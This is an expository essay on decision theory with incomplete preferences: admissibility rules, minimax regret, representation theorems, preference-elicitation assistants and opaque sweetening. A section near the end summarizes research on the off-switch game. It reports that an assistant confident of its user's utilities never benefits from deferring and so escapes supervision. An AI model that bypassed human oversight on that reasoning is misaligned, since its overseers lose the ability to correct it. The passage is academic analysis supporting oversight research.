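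This result holds more generally. Suppose there are finitely many options and the set of admissible utility functions includes all averages and limits of its members. If an option is best under none of these functions, some random choice among the other options is better under all of them. The dispute between maximality and V-admissibility then disappears for agents who can randomize freely, since W is no longer maximal when the coin toss is an option. The dispute remains for agents who cannot randomize freely. For example, a committee may have to publish reasons for its decision, and a coin toss may not be an acceptable reason. W is then the only available option that avoids a shortfall of more than 0.12.

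The case for accepting W also depends on whether t has a definite value. If an adviser is choosing for a client who has a definite t that the adviser doesn't know, a shortfall of 0.2 is a real loss to the client. The adviser may reasonably accept a small shortfall in every case to avoid a large one in some. But if the investor's own preferences don't determine t, no fact about t could make the choice a mistake. Regret then measures disagreement between valuations the investor has not chosen between, and it is less clear why the largest disagreement should decide the choice.

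V-admissibility has a drawback too, because an agent who uses it cannot work out which options are acceptable by comparing them in pairs, whereas an agent who accepts any maximal option can. If the only options are W and X, W is V-admissible because it is best when t is at most 0.56. If the only options are W and Y, W is V-admissible because it is best when t is at least 0.64. When all three options are available, W is not V-admissible, because no single value of t makes it best against both X and Y, which is Levi's reason for excluding it.

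The test often leaves several options. Levi allowed agents to narrow these down with a secondary test, such as security against bad results. An investor who applied maximin only to X and Y would take Y.

### Removing an option nobody chose

Suppose X becomes unavailable. The best remaining option when t is 0.8 is W, at 0.68, so Y's greatest regret falls from 0.2 to 0.08. W's greatest regret is still 0.12, from the case where t is 0.4. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from W to Y, even though the investor would not have chosen X.

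| Available options | X | Y | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and W | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | W |
| Y and W | – | 0.08 | 0.12 | Y |
| X and W | 0.08 | – | 0.12 | X |
| X and Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | Either |

If Y is removed instead, the choice moves from W to X. W loses to X and to Y in pairwise comparisons but is chosen when both are available. This violates even the weaker half of axiom α, which requires a chosen option to stay acceptable when the menu shrinks. V-admissibility and maximality both satisfy that condition. Maximin satisfies all of α, since an option's lowest value does not depend on the other options.

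A defender of minimax regret can reply that the switch follows from the rule's purpose, which is to limit how much an agent could miss out on. An investor who takes Y when X is available risks missing out on a certain £50 whose utility may be 0.8, but they don't run that risk when X is unavailable. An agent who must answer for missed opportunities, such as a fund manager whose clients compare the fund with the best-performing one, has a reason to care which opportunities were available.

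The reply is weaker for an investor who cares only about what they end up with, and for this investor the dependence on the menu is a fault. They learn nothing about t when X is removed, and the prizes and chances in W and Y stay the same. A salesperson could also exploit the rule. If the investor would otherwise take Y, the salesperson could get them to buy W by adding X to the brochure, knowing that they would not buy X.

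An investor who can get more information about t may avoid the problem, and an assistant that asks well-chosen questions can reduce regret directly.

### The choice of scale

Maximin and minimax regret also depend on which two outcomes we give fixed utilities. Setting £0 at 0 and £100 at 1 is a convention. Multiplying all the values of a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences between gambles that it represents, so we could instead keep £0 at 0 and set £50 at 1. The utility of £100 is then 1/t, which lies between 1.25 and 2.5.

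| Option | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.6/t | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| W | 0.5 + 0.28/t | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Maximin now picks X instead of Y, and minimax regret picks Y instead of W, although the investor's preferences have not changed. The new scale gives more weight to the functions under which £50 is worth little compared with £100, because it stretches them the most. Maximality and V-admissibility give the same results on both scales because they compare options under one function at a time.

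Jansen and colleagues avoid comparing functions on different scales by giving the worst outcome in the problem a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as the first table does. This scaling makes the calculation definite, but it doesn't show that the difference between best and worst matters equally under every admissible function. An investor who relies on maximin or minimax regret has to defend that assumption.

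One way to stop the choice depending on the utility scale is to convert utilities into money. An option's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that is exactly as good as the option. For X, it is £50 under every admissible function. If t is 0.8, the certainty equivalents of Y and W are both below £50. An investor who picks the option with the highest worst-case certainty equivalent therefore takes X, whichever scale they use.

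### Representing preferences by a set of functions

The example starts with a set of utility functions and derives preferences from it. A representation theorem goes in the other direction, starting with an agent's preferences and showing when a set of functions can describe them. Robert Aumann began this work in 1962 by asking how much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the remaining axioms:

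- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- "At least as good as" is transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. This is the independence axiom for lotteries, which is different from independence for set rankings.
- Preferences are continuous. If each lottery in a sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another sequence, and both sequences approach a limit, the first limit is at least as good as the second.

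Under these conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Two lotteries are unranked when the functions disagree about which has the higher expected utility. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or all sums of money from £0 to £100. Complete preferences are the special case in which a single function is enough.

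Under the theorem, an agent with incomplete preferences can be described by a set of utility functions. The agent considers one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. This does not imply that the agent is torn between several complete sets of preferences. An agent who does not accept the independence axiom may have preferences that no such set can describe.

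#### Different sets, same preferences

Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, though several sets can still represent the same preferences. In the investor's case, the two functions with t = 0.4 and t = 0.8 are enough. If one lottery is at least as good as another at both of these values, it is at least as good at every value between them, because the difference between the lotteries' values changes linearly with t.

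V-admissibility can still depend on which set the agent uses. If W is replaced with a slightly better option that pays £50 with a 50 per cent chance, £100 with a 31 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, the new option is worth 0.5t + 0.31. At t = 0.6 it is worth 0.61, more than either X or Y, so it is V-admissible if the set includes the whole range. At the two ends of the range it is worth 0.51 and 0.71, less than the best option in each case, so it is not V-admissible if the set contains only those two functions. The investor's preferences are the same whichever set is used. Levi responded by requiring the set to contain every weighted average of its members, since each average is a potential resolution of the conflict between them.

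The ends of the range cause a smaller difficulty. Suppose the investor must choose between £50 for sure and a 40 per cent chance of £100. They prefer the £50, because it is better for every t above 0.4 and equally good when t is exactly 0.4. But the gamble ties for best when t is 0.4, so it is V-admissible although it is not maximal.

*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) strengthens the 2004 theorem and removes this difficulty. An Aumann utility is a function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers the first. Gorno proves that preferences satisfying the theorem's conditions can be represented using only Aumann utilities. For the investor, this means excluding the values 0.4 and 0.8 and keeping everything between them. An option that is best under an Aumann utility must be maximal, because any option the agent preferred to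 it would have a higher expected utility. Gorno uses these functions to describe the maximal options.

Maximizing a single Aumann utility is therefore a quick way to find a maximal option, but the utility doesn't show the gaps in the agent's preferences. The function with t = 0.5 agrees with every preference the investor has, but it also ranks Y above X, which the investor does not.

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) characterizes the preferences that a compact set of functions can represent when every function in the set preserves both strict preference and equal goodness. A compact set includes its own limits, so the investor's range without its ends is not compact. Leonetti (2025) shows that a similar characterization fails when the set of outcomes is uncountable, meaning too large to arrange in a list, which answers a question that Dubra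 and colleagues left open. Stronger or weaker continuity requirements also change which functions the set can contain. These complications do not affect an investor with three possible prizes.

### Choosing a portfolio

In practice, an investor compares more than three sums of money and can divide their money in endlessly many ways. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, show how to choose in such cases without first finding the whole utility function. They consider every utility function that meets certain criteria. Some criteria come from particular choices, such as preferring one lottery to another. The others describe the general shape of the function:

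- A risk-averse investor finds a certain sum at least as good as any gamble with the same average payoff.
- An investor with an S-shaped function is risk averse about gains and welcomes risk when facing losses.
- For a prudent investor, the value of an extra pound falls quickly at low levels of wealth and more slowly at higher ones.

These criteria can be very informative. Risk aversion alone implies that £50 for sure is at least as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing, so t is at least 0.5. In the example with X, Y and W, this bound halves X's greatest regret from 0.2 to 0.1, so X replaces W as the minimax-regret choice.

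The calculation treats the utility of each sum of money as an unknown number. A judgement that one lottery is at least as good as another becomes a linear inequality between these numbers, because expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by known probabilities. Risk aversion adds inequalities that stop the utility function from getting steeper as wealth increases. Finding the lowest expected utility a portfolio could have is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with thousands of unknowns. If the utilities at certain sums are fixed, the lowest risk-averse function between two neighbouring sums is a straight line, so the program does not have to consider curves.

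Armbruster and Delage formulate the choice in three ways. The investor can maximize worst-case expected utility, maximize the worst-case certainty equivalent, or require the chosen portfolio to be at least as good as some benchmark under every admissible utility function. The third extends stochastic dominance, which usually considers every utility function that increases with money, or every such function that also represents risk aversion. A working draft of the paper illustrates the results with a portfolio allocation problem.

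A simple portfolio shows how much the formulations can differ. Suppose the investor has £50 and can put any share s of it into an asset that doubles with a 60 per cent chance and otherwise becomes worthless, keeping the rest in cash. Suppose also that utility rises linearly from £0 to £50 and, possibly at a different rate, from £50 to £100, so that t is the only unknown. The portfolio's expected utility is then t + s(0.6 − t).

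- For any share below 100 per cent, worst-case expected utility occurs at t = 0.4, where it equals 0.4 + 0.2s. Maximizing it means investing everything.
- The certainty equivalent is £50 if the investor keeps all their money in cash. If they invest any of it and t is 0.8, the certainty equivalent is £50 minus £12.50 times s. Maximizing the worst case means investing nothing.
- Minimax regret, which is not one of the three formulations, means investing half. The greatest regret is then 0.1, just as it was for the coin toss.

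If the portfolio must be at least as good as a benchmark for every t, the choice depends on the benchmark. When the benchmark is W, s must be at least 0.4 to meet the requirement at t = 0.4 and at most 0.6 to meet it at t = 0.8. Among these portfolios, the one with s = 0.6 has the highest average payoff, £56 compared with W's £53. When the benchmark is £50 in cash, the investor must keep everything in cash, because any risky investment is worse than cash when t is above 0.6.

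All these results follow from the same information about the investor. The answers "everything" and "nothing" differ because the methods use different scales. Maximizing worst-case expected utility treats the utilities of £0 and £100 as fixed, while the certainty equivalent measures every portfolio in money. The certainty equivalent seems easier to defend for a real investor, who can understand a sum of money without knowing how the utility functions were scaled. It is also very cautious in this example, since an investor who used it would reject any investment that is worse than cash under even one admissible function.

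*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) introduces measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, uses them to define when one agent's preferences are more incomplete than another's, and shows the effect on behaviour in a simple portfolio choice. For the investor above, a natural measure would be the width of the range for t. The paper also proposes payment schemes that give people an incentive to reveal how incomplete their preferences are, since asking them may not be a reliable way to find out.

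### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The investor knew every probability and was unsure only about the value of £50. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in tastes and distinguishes it from indecisiveness in beliefs. An agent who is indecisive in beliefs has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Many agents are indecisive in both ways.

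Uncertainty about probabilities can make further options admissible. Suppose the investor knows only that Y's chance of paying £100 is between 50 and 70 per cent, while W's chances are still known exactly. If Y's chance is 50 per cent and t is 0.5, X and Y are each worth 0.5 and W is worth 0.53. W is best under this admissible combination of utility function and probability, so Levi's objection to it no longer applies.

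Jansen and colleagues combine a set of probability distributions with a "preference system", which consists of two rankings, either of which may be incomplete. One ranks outcomes, and the other ranks exchanges of one outcome for another, which records how strong some of the preferences are. For example, an agent might judge that replacing C with A is a bigger improvement than replacing D with B. Choices alone can reveal much of the ranking of outcomes, but learning the ranking of exchanges usually requires asking the agent which of two hypothetical exchanges they would rather make.

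This extra information can settle a choice that earlier rules left open. The following example is equivalent to one from Jansen and colleagues, with A to D again ranked from best to worst.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action p | D | A |
| Action q | B | C |

The outcome sets of p and q are {A, D} and {B, C}, which an agent who knew only the order of the outcomes could not rank. Suppose the agent also knows that state 2 is at least as likely as state 1, and that going from C to A is a bigger improvement than going from D to B. Choosing p instead of q gains the bigger improvement in state 2 and gives up the smaller one in state 1, so p has a higher expected utility under every admissible combination of probabilities and utilities. An agent following the worst-case rule would still choose q, because its worst outcome, C, is better than p's worst outcome, D. Jansen and colleagues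 object that using the rule here means willingly ignoring information.

#### Checking consistency

An agent's answers about outcomes and exchanges may contradict each other. For example, someone who prefers C to A contradicts themselves if they also say that replacing B with A is at least as big an improvement as replacing B with C. A preference system is consistent if some utility function agrees with all its rankings. Jansen and colleagues check this with a linear program. It looks for utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy every ranking, with a gap of at least ε (epsilon) wherever the ranking is strict, and makes ε as large as possible. The system is consistent exactly when the largest possible ε is above 0.

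The agent can also set a smallest noticeable difference, δ (delta). A utility function then counts only if every strict preference, between outcomes or between exchanges, corresponds to a difference of at least δ. A higher δ leaves fewer functions, which narrows the range of possible values for each action. If two actions are hard to separate, an adviser can raise δ until the chosen rule separates them. The adviser then asks whether the agent is content to ignore smaller differences, and makes no recommendation if the answer is no.

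#### Choosing between three jobs

Jansen and colleagues apply these methods to someone with three job offers. Each job's monthly salary and benefits depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs.

| Job | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000; all five benefits | 2,700; overtime premium, child care | 2,300; overtime premium, child care, training | 1,000; none |
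| 2 | 3,500; overtime premium, flexible hours | 2,400; overtime premium, child care | 1,700; overtime premium, child care | 2,500; overtime premium |
| 3 | 3,000; overtime premium, child care, training | 1,000; overtime premium | 2,000; overtime premium | 3,000; overtime premium, promotion prospects, flexible hours |

The applicant ranks one result above another only if its salary is at least as high, its benefits include all of the other's, and at least one of the two is better. She cannot compare different benefits or trade benefits against salary. She can rank some exchanges by their salary differences, provided that the change in benefits is also at least as good. All she knows about the probabilities is that scenario 1 is at least as likely as scenario 2, scenario 2 as scenario 3, and scenario 3 as scenario 4.

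Job 1 is better than the other two jobs in scenarios 1 to 3 and worse than both in scenario 4. If the four scenarios are about equally likely and the loss in scenario 4 matters enough, another job can be better overall. No job is at least as good as another under every admissible combination of utilities and probabilities, so all three are maximal.

Other tests favour Job 1. A job passes one of them if there is a utility function under which it is best for every admissible probability distribution, and only Job 1 passes. Jobs 2 and 3 fail because the applicant's information allows scenario 1 to be certain, and Job 1 is better than the others in that scenario. They would fail however good they were in the remaining scenarios, so the result is only limited support for Job 1.

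The ranges of expected utility also favour Job 1. With δ at 0.03, expected utility is between 0.415 and 1 for Job 1, between about 0.32 and 0.7 for Job 2, and between 0.22 and 0.7 for Job 3. Job 1 has the highest lower end and the highest upper end, so the applicant would choose it under a cautious rule, an optimistic rule or any weighted average of the two. However, the ranges overlap, so interval dominance excludes none of the jobs. As with the tedious form, the ranges do not show which values occur together. They give the applicant a reason to take Job 1 only if she accepts a rule based on their endpoints.

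#### Several goals at once

In *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022) use the same approach when an agent scores outcomes on several goals. Some scores measure how much better one outcome is than another, while others only rank the outcomes. A common method is to reject an action only if another is at least as good on every goal in every state, and better on at least one goal in at least one state. This usually leaves many actions, because the method does not use probabilities or the sizes of differences.

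They instead say that one action dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every admissible probability distribution and every utility function that respects the agent's rankings and δ. Checking this takes one linear program for each extreme point of the set of distributions. The job example has four extreme points, which spread the probability equally over the first scenario, the first two, the first three and all four. Every other admissible distribution is a weighted average of these, so an action that does at least as well as another at all four points does at least as well under every admissible distribution.

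Raising δ can only make this test more decisive, because an action that dominated all the others still does and rejected actions stay rejected. An agent can regard an action that dominates all the others as optimal. If there is no such action, the agent is left with the actions that no other action strictly dominates. Jansen and colleagues interpret these only as actions that the available information gives no grounds to reject.

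## An assistant that can ask its user about preferences

An adviser who chooses for the investor starts out knowing only that t, the utility of £50, is between 0.4 and 0.8. The adviser can remove all regret by asking whether the investor prefers £50 for sure to a 60 per cent chance of £100. If the answer is yes, t is above 0.6 and X is the best of the three options. If the answer is no, t is at most 0.6 and Y is best.

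Other questions help less. Suppose the adviser asks about a 50 per cent chance instead. If the answer is no, t is at most 0.5, and Y is best. If the answer is yes, t is above 0.5 and at most 0.8. The minimax-regret choice is then X, which could fall short of Y by 0.1. Before the question, the choice was W, with a maximum regret of 0.12, so in the worst case the question reduces maximum regret by only 0.02.

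| Does the investor prefer £50 to this chance of £100? | Greatest regret if yes | Greatest regret if no | Average gain if every t is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent | 0.12 (choose W) | 0 (choose Y) | 0.02 |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 (choose X) | 0 (choose Y) | 0.04 |
| 60 per cent | 0 (choose X) | 0 (choose Y) | 0.05 |
| 70 per cent | 0 (choose X) | 0.1 (choose Y) | 0.04 |

The last column is for an adviser who treats every t as equally likely and maximizes expected utility. Without asking, this adviser's expected utility is 0.6 from either X or Y. The question about a 45 per cent chance is worth a little to this adviser but nothing to an adviser who considers only the worst case, because regret could stay at 0.12. A question that could not change the choice is worth nothing to either.

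### Asking until little regret remains

Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what someone prefers, usually by asking. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe a method for software that recommends products:

1. Record what the user has said as constraints on their utility function.
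2. Find the minimax-regret option under those constraints.
3. If its greatest regret is below a chosen threshold, recommend it.
4. Otherwise, ask a question, add the answer to the constraints and return to step 2.

Regret here measures the software's ignorance of the user, not a feeling the user might have. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that a probability distribution over utility functions would sometimes be better, but a reasonable one is hard to construct for a wide range of users. They add that procurement clients have wanted a guarantee that they are not missing possible savings, which an average over such a distribution cannot provide.

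Some objections to minimax regret matter less when the user can answer questions. If the answers leave an option with no regret, that option is best under every admissible utility function, so maximality, V-admissibility and maximin all permit it too. But if the software stops while some regret remains, its threshold for stopping still depends on how it scales the utility functions.

Besides using the threshold, *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) stops asking when no question would reduce regret by enough to justify the user's time and effort. For example, an investor who would give up 0.03 of utility to avoid a question should not have to answer one that reduces regret by 0.02.

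Choosing the question is harder when there are many unknown utilities. One strategy halves the widest range each time. Regret can never exceed m, the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on any configuration's total utility, including unavailable configurations. With n unknown utilities, the strategy reduces regret to ε or less after about n log₂(m/ε) questions, but it can waste questions on features that no available product has. Halving the investor's range happens to give the ideal question, because the ranking of X and Y reverses exactly at the midpoint, 0.6.

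Under the current-solution strategy, the assistant asks only about utilities that affect the minimax-regret option or the rival that could beat it by the most. In a version that compares whole options, the assistant could first ask whether the investor prefers W or Y. An investor who prefers W has a t above 0.64 and should take X. Otherwise, Y becomes the minimax-regret choice, with a greatest regret of 0.04, and a second question comparing X and Y determines which to take.

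#### A test with simulated users

Boutilier and colleagues tested several strategies on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. In each of 45 trials, they drew a simulated user's utility function at random from within the starting bounds and used it to answer every question accurately. Regret started at about 18 per cent of the best option's value. The current-solution strategy reduced it to under 2 per cent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, the strategy reduced regret from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions.

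Each car-rental question took 83 seconds on average to compute, but limiting the computation to five seconds did not make the questions less effective. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, but Boutilier and colleagues chose large problems to test the limits of the computation. They consider 160 questions reasonable when the stakes are high.

The test shows that the method can find a good option without learning the whole utility function, but not how it works with people, who make mistakes and may have no answer to a question. Boutilier and colleagues say that user studies are needed and that the method must handle errors better.

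#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have addressed some of these limits. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) assumes that only a few of a product's many attributes matter to any one user. It reports that its method achieved low regret with far less questioning on artificial and real data, and that a user study supported the method's practicality. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) reviews two ways to handle uncertain answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair allow for a limited number of inconsistent answers, while Sauré and Vielma update a probability distribution after each answer.

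An assistant can achieve low regret in one choice without having learned the user's preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises this objection because it aims to learn each stakeholder's utilities and reuse them as the available policies change. For example, once the assistant learns that the investor's t is at most 0.6, it can choose between X, Y and W with no regret. But if the next choice is between £50 and a 50 per cent chance of £100, t could still be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and either option could fall short by 0.1. An assistant that will make many choices for the same person may therefore need to ask questions that the first choice does not require.

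### When the user has no answer

So far, t has had a definite value that the adviser did not know. Suppose instead that the investor prefers £50 to any chance of £100 below 55 per cent, prefers any chance above 65 per cent to £50, and does not rank £50 against the chances in between. Good questions can narrow the range for t from 0.4–0.8 to 0.55–0.65, but no further, because the investor has no more preferences to report. The minimax-regret choice is then W, with a greatest regret of 0.045. If the adviser set a threshold of 0.04, the procedure would keep generating questions that the investor cannot answer.

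The procedure does end if the investor has to answer every question. Asked to choose between £50 and a 60 per cent chance of £100, they might pick the £50 because they have to pick something. The software then records that t is above 0.6, recommends X and reports no regret. X is a permissible choice, but the record wrongly implies that the investor prefers £50 to a 59 per cent chance of £100, and the software may later reject such a gamble on their behalf.

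The software may never detect the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues designed their strategies never to ask a question that a user could answer inconsistently. Once the software has recorded that t is above 0.6, it would not ask about a 59 per cent chance, even though the investor might well take it. A method that allows for inconsistent answers might ask again, but it would treat one of the two choices as an error, although neither is an error if the options are unranked.

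Letting users say "I don't know" helps only if the software interprets the answer correctly. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating it as near indifference and requiring the two utilities to be close. This would put t close to 0.6, so the software would wrongly conclude that the investor prefers a 64 per cent chance of £100 to the £50. The sweetening test can distinguish near indifference from a real gap.

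The software could instead leave the range unchanged and record the pair as unranked. It could still ask about chances near 40 or 80 per cent, where the investor may have clear preferences. But a tired user might also say "I don't know" to avoid thinking, so the software should treat the pair as only provisionally unranked when the stakes justify another question.

### An assistant that can defer

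Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that can act, do nothing or defer to its user. Their model builds on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The assistant recommends a new action as an alternative to the status quo. If it defers, the user either allows the new action or switches the assistant off and keeps the status quo. The assistant's only goal is to maximize the user's utility, which it estimates from the user's earlier choices. The user reports those choices honestly but may choose the worse option by mistake.

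Suppose the investor already holds Y and the assistant could exchange it for X. The assistant thinks t is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Exchanging at once has an expected utility of 0.65, and doing nothing has 0.6. Deferring to an investor who always picks the better option has an expected utility of 0.7, because the investor keeps Y if t is 0.5 and takes X if t is 0.8. If the investor picks the worse option one time in five, the expected utility of deferring falls to 0.67, which is still the highest. At two times in five, it falls to 0.64, and the assistant should exchange at once.

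Benavoli and colleagues prove the general results behind this example. An assistant that is uncertain of the user's utilities does at least as well by deferring to a user who never errs as by acting or doing nothing. An assistant that is certain of them never does best by deferring to a user who sometimes errs, because deferring only adds a chance of the worse option. If sending a message itself lowers utility, such an assistant never does best by deferring, even to a user who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistant must represent its own uncertainty to remain under the supervision of people who make mistakes.

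#### The argument about incomplete preferences

The argument then turns to a user who has two utility functions and makes no mistakes. When the functions disagree and the user has to choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the user averages them, with a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y under the two functions, m the average weight on the first function and τ (tau) the standard deviation of the weight. The probability that the user picks x is then approximately

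Φ( (m·d₁ + (1 − m)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the investor's two functions have t at 0.5 and 0.7, so X is worse than Y by 0.1 under one and better by 0.1 under the other. If m is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the investor picks X about 16 per cent of the time. If they were choosing between £50 and a 40 per cent chance of £100, they would almost always pick the £50, because it is better under both functions.

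An assistant that assumes complete preferences would interpret 16 per cent of this investor's choices as mistakes. If it is also certain of the investor's utilities, the earlier result implies that deferring is never its best option. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want users to be able to say that they cannot compare two options. They make the same criticism of language model training, where people usually have to say which of two answers they prefer, and call this procedure flawed from the start.

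Their alternative assistant learns several utility functions at once. In a demonstration, an artificial user picks from each menu every option that is best under at least one of two functions. From 100 such choices, the method recovers both functions, but only up to changes that preserve the order of the options. This is enough to identify maximal options but not to calculate regret, which depends on the distances between utilities.

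Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when there are several utility functions, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring to a user who makes no mistakes. This is weaker than showing that the assistant should defer, because if the investor does not rank X against Y, exchanging Y for X at once is not dominated either. An assistant that never asks is therefore also consistent with the theorem. Benavoli and colleagues say that such an assistant remains undecided and takes no action, but that is an additional rule for handling unranked options.

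The argument about forced answers also depends on how people choose their answers. An investor who always settles a hard choice by taking the safer option will seem perfectly consistent, so the assistant will not suspect errors but will record a preference the investor does not have. The conclusion that the assistant avoids supervision applies only if the assistant has no uncertainty. An uncertain assistant that misreads the investor's choices as errors may still do best by deferring. The case for representing uncertainty is therefore stronger than the case for representing incomplete preferences, although the paper's title presents both as requirements.

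The paper gives no evidence about how often people face forced choices between unranked options. Its main simulation covers 1,000 artificial users, each with a single utility function. The paper also assumes that differences in belief between user and assistant do not matter, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail when those differences do matter.

### Three policies for unranked options

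An assistant that has asked every useful question may still face options that its user does not rank. It can choose any maximal option, defer to the user or keep more than one option open.

Choosing any maximal option saves the user's time, and it works well when the gap is real and the choice is minor. But the assistant may have mistaken its own ignorance for a gap in the user's preferences. If t is in fact 0.8, an assistant that takes Y leaves the investor 0.2 worse off. The policy also gives the assistant discretion that someone else could exploit. If a shop pays a commission on one of two phones that Alice does not rank, the assistant could always choose that phone without going against her preferences. Picking at random would prevent this.

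Deferring to the user works better when the user may know something the assistant does not. It also suits choices that people want to make for themselves even when they have no preference, such as which parent to save when they can save only one. But if the user's own preferences do not rank the options, deferring does not change that, and what happens next may depend on the default. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the user keeps the status quo unless the new action is better. If Alice has no phone and does not rank the two on offer, a default of buying neither would leave her, like Buridan's ass, with something worse than either.

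Keeping both options open is useful when a preference may still form. For example, Bob can attend both trial lessons before he pays for a course. The assistant can also offer a shortlist, which lets it recommend and ask at the same time. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. For the investor, the best shortlist of two is X and Y, since one of them is best whatever the value of t. The investor's choice between them also answers the question about a 60 per cent chance, and knowing that answer removes all regret.

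While the assistant waits, courses can fill up and offers can expire. In the example where t is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, waiting for the investor to learn the value of t is worth 0.05 more than exchanging at once, so exchanging at once is better if the delay loses more than 0.05. If the investor's preferences have a gap that will never close, waiting gains nothing, and the assistant should return the choice to them, or take any maximal option if they have already said that they don't mind.

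## Two boxes holding prizes that cannot be compared

An agent whose preferences have a permanent gap can take any maximal option if they know what each option will bring. It is harder to say what they should do when they don't know which of two unranked outcomes an option will lead to. Hare (2010) raised this problem in *Take the sugar* with a case philosophers now call opaque sweetening.

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses holidays as the prizes. You do not rank a skiing holiday, A, against a beach holiday, B. Adding $20 to either improves it, giving A+ or B+, but A+ and B are still unranked, and so are B+ and A. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday's voucher goes into a larger box and which into a regular one, then adds $20 to the larger box. You may take one box without looking inside first.

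| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A+ | B+ |
| Regular box | B | A |

If the coin landed heads, you have no preference between A+ and B. If it landed tails, you have no preference between B+ and A. You therefore know that you do not prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular one.

Yet the larger box has the higher expected utility under every completion of your preferences. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences you already have. If u is a utility function for any completion, the larger box is better by

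½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Both terms are positive because you prefer each holiday with $20 to the same holiday without it. Suppose one completion assigns $1,000 to skiing and $500 to the beach. The larger box then averages $770 and the regular box $750. A completion that swaps the two values gives the same averages.

### Prospectism and deferentialism

Hare describes the problem as a fork in the road for decision theorists, and he developed a theory for each branch.

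Prospectism permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion. It amounts to V-admissibility with the completions as the admissible utility functions. It allows an agent choosing directly between A, A+ and B to take either A+ or B, but requires an agent choosing between the two boxes to take the larger one.

Bales and colleagues give Hare's two reasons for this verdict. The first is that the extra money counts in favour of the larger box, and nothing you know counts in favour of the regular one. The second comes from a simpler game with one box, which holds A or B depending on a coin toss. You can take the box alone or the box plus some money, and you clearly must take the money. In both games, you are choosing between an even chance of A or B and an even chance of A+ or B+. If only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, you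 must therefore take the larger box in the two-box game.

Under deferentialism, you may do what your fully informed self would permit. If you looked inside the boxes, you would have no preference between the contents, however the coin had landed, and you could take either. You already know this, so you may take either box without looking.

To make this a general theory, Hare lets the agent use a different completion in each state. The agent could use one that ranks B above A+ if the coin landed heads, and one that ranks A above B+ if it landed tails. The regular box then comes out best. Deferentialism permits any option that comes out best under some choice of completions, one for each state, while prospectism requires the same completion in every state.

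Hare cautiously prefers prospectism. A review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* describes a rescuer who has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving another in two and a half. Under deferentialism, the rescuer may still have no preference when they don't know which person each rescue would save. Prospectism requires the faster rescue if each rescue is equally likely to save either person. Prospectism's advice seems better, because the faster rescue gives each person the same chance of being saved as the slower one, with a shorter wait.

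### Competitiveness

Bales and colleagues take the other side. They call an action competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Their principle of Competitiveness says that a competitive action is always permissible, provided the choice does not affect how likely the states are. Without that restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could justify staying out of an uncomfortable shelter by reasoning that they will either die or survive, and that the shelter is no improvement in either case.

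Both boxes are competitive, so Competitiveness permits you to take either. Prospectism violates that principle. The one-box game is different because taking the money is better whichever holiday is in the box. Bales and colleagues therefore deny that two games with the same outcomes and probabilities always call for the same choice.

They also reply to Hare's reasons. Against the first, they imagine someone who has lost all their clothes in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual-clothes shop. It also adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box.

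| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit and dollar | Casual voucher and dollar |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

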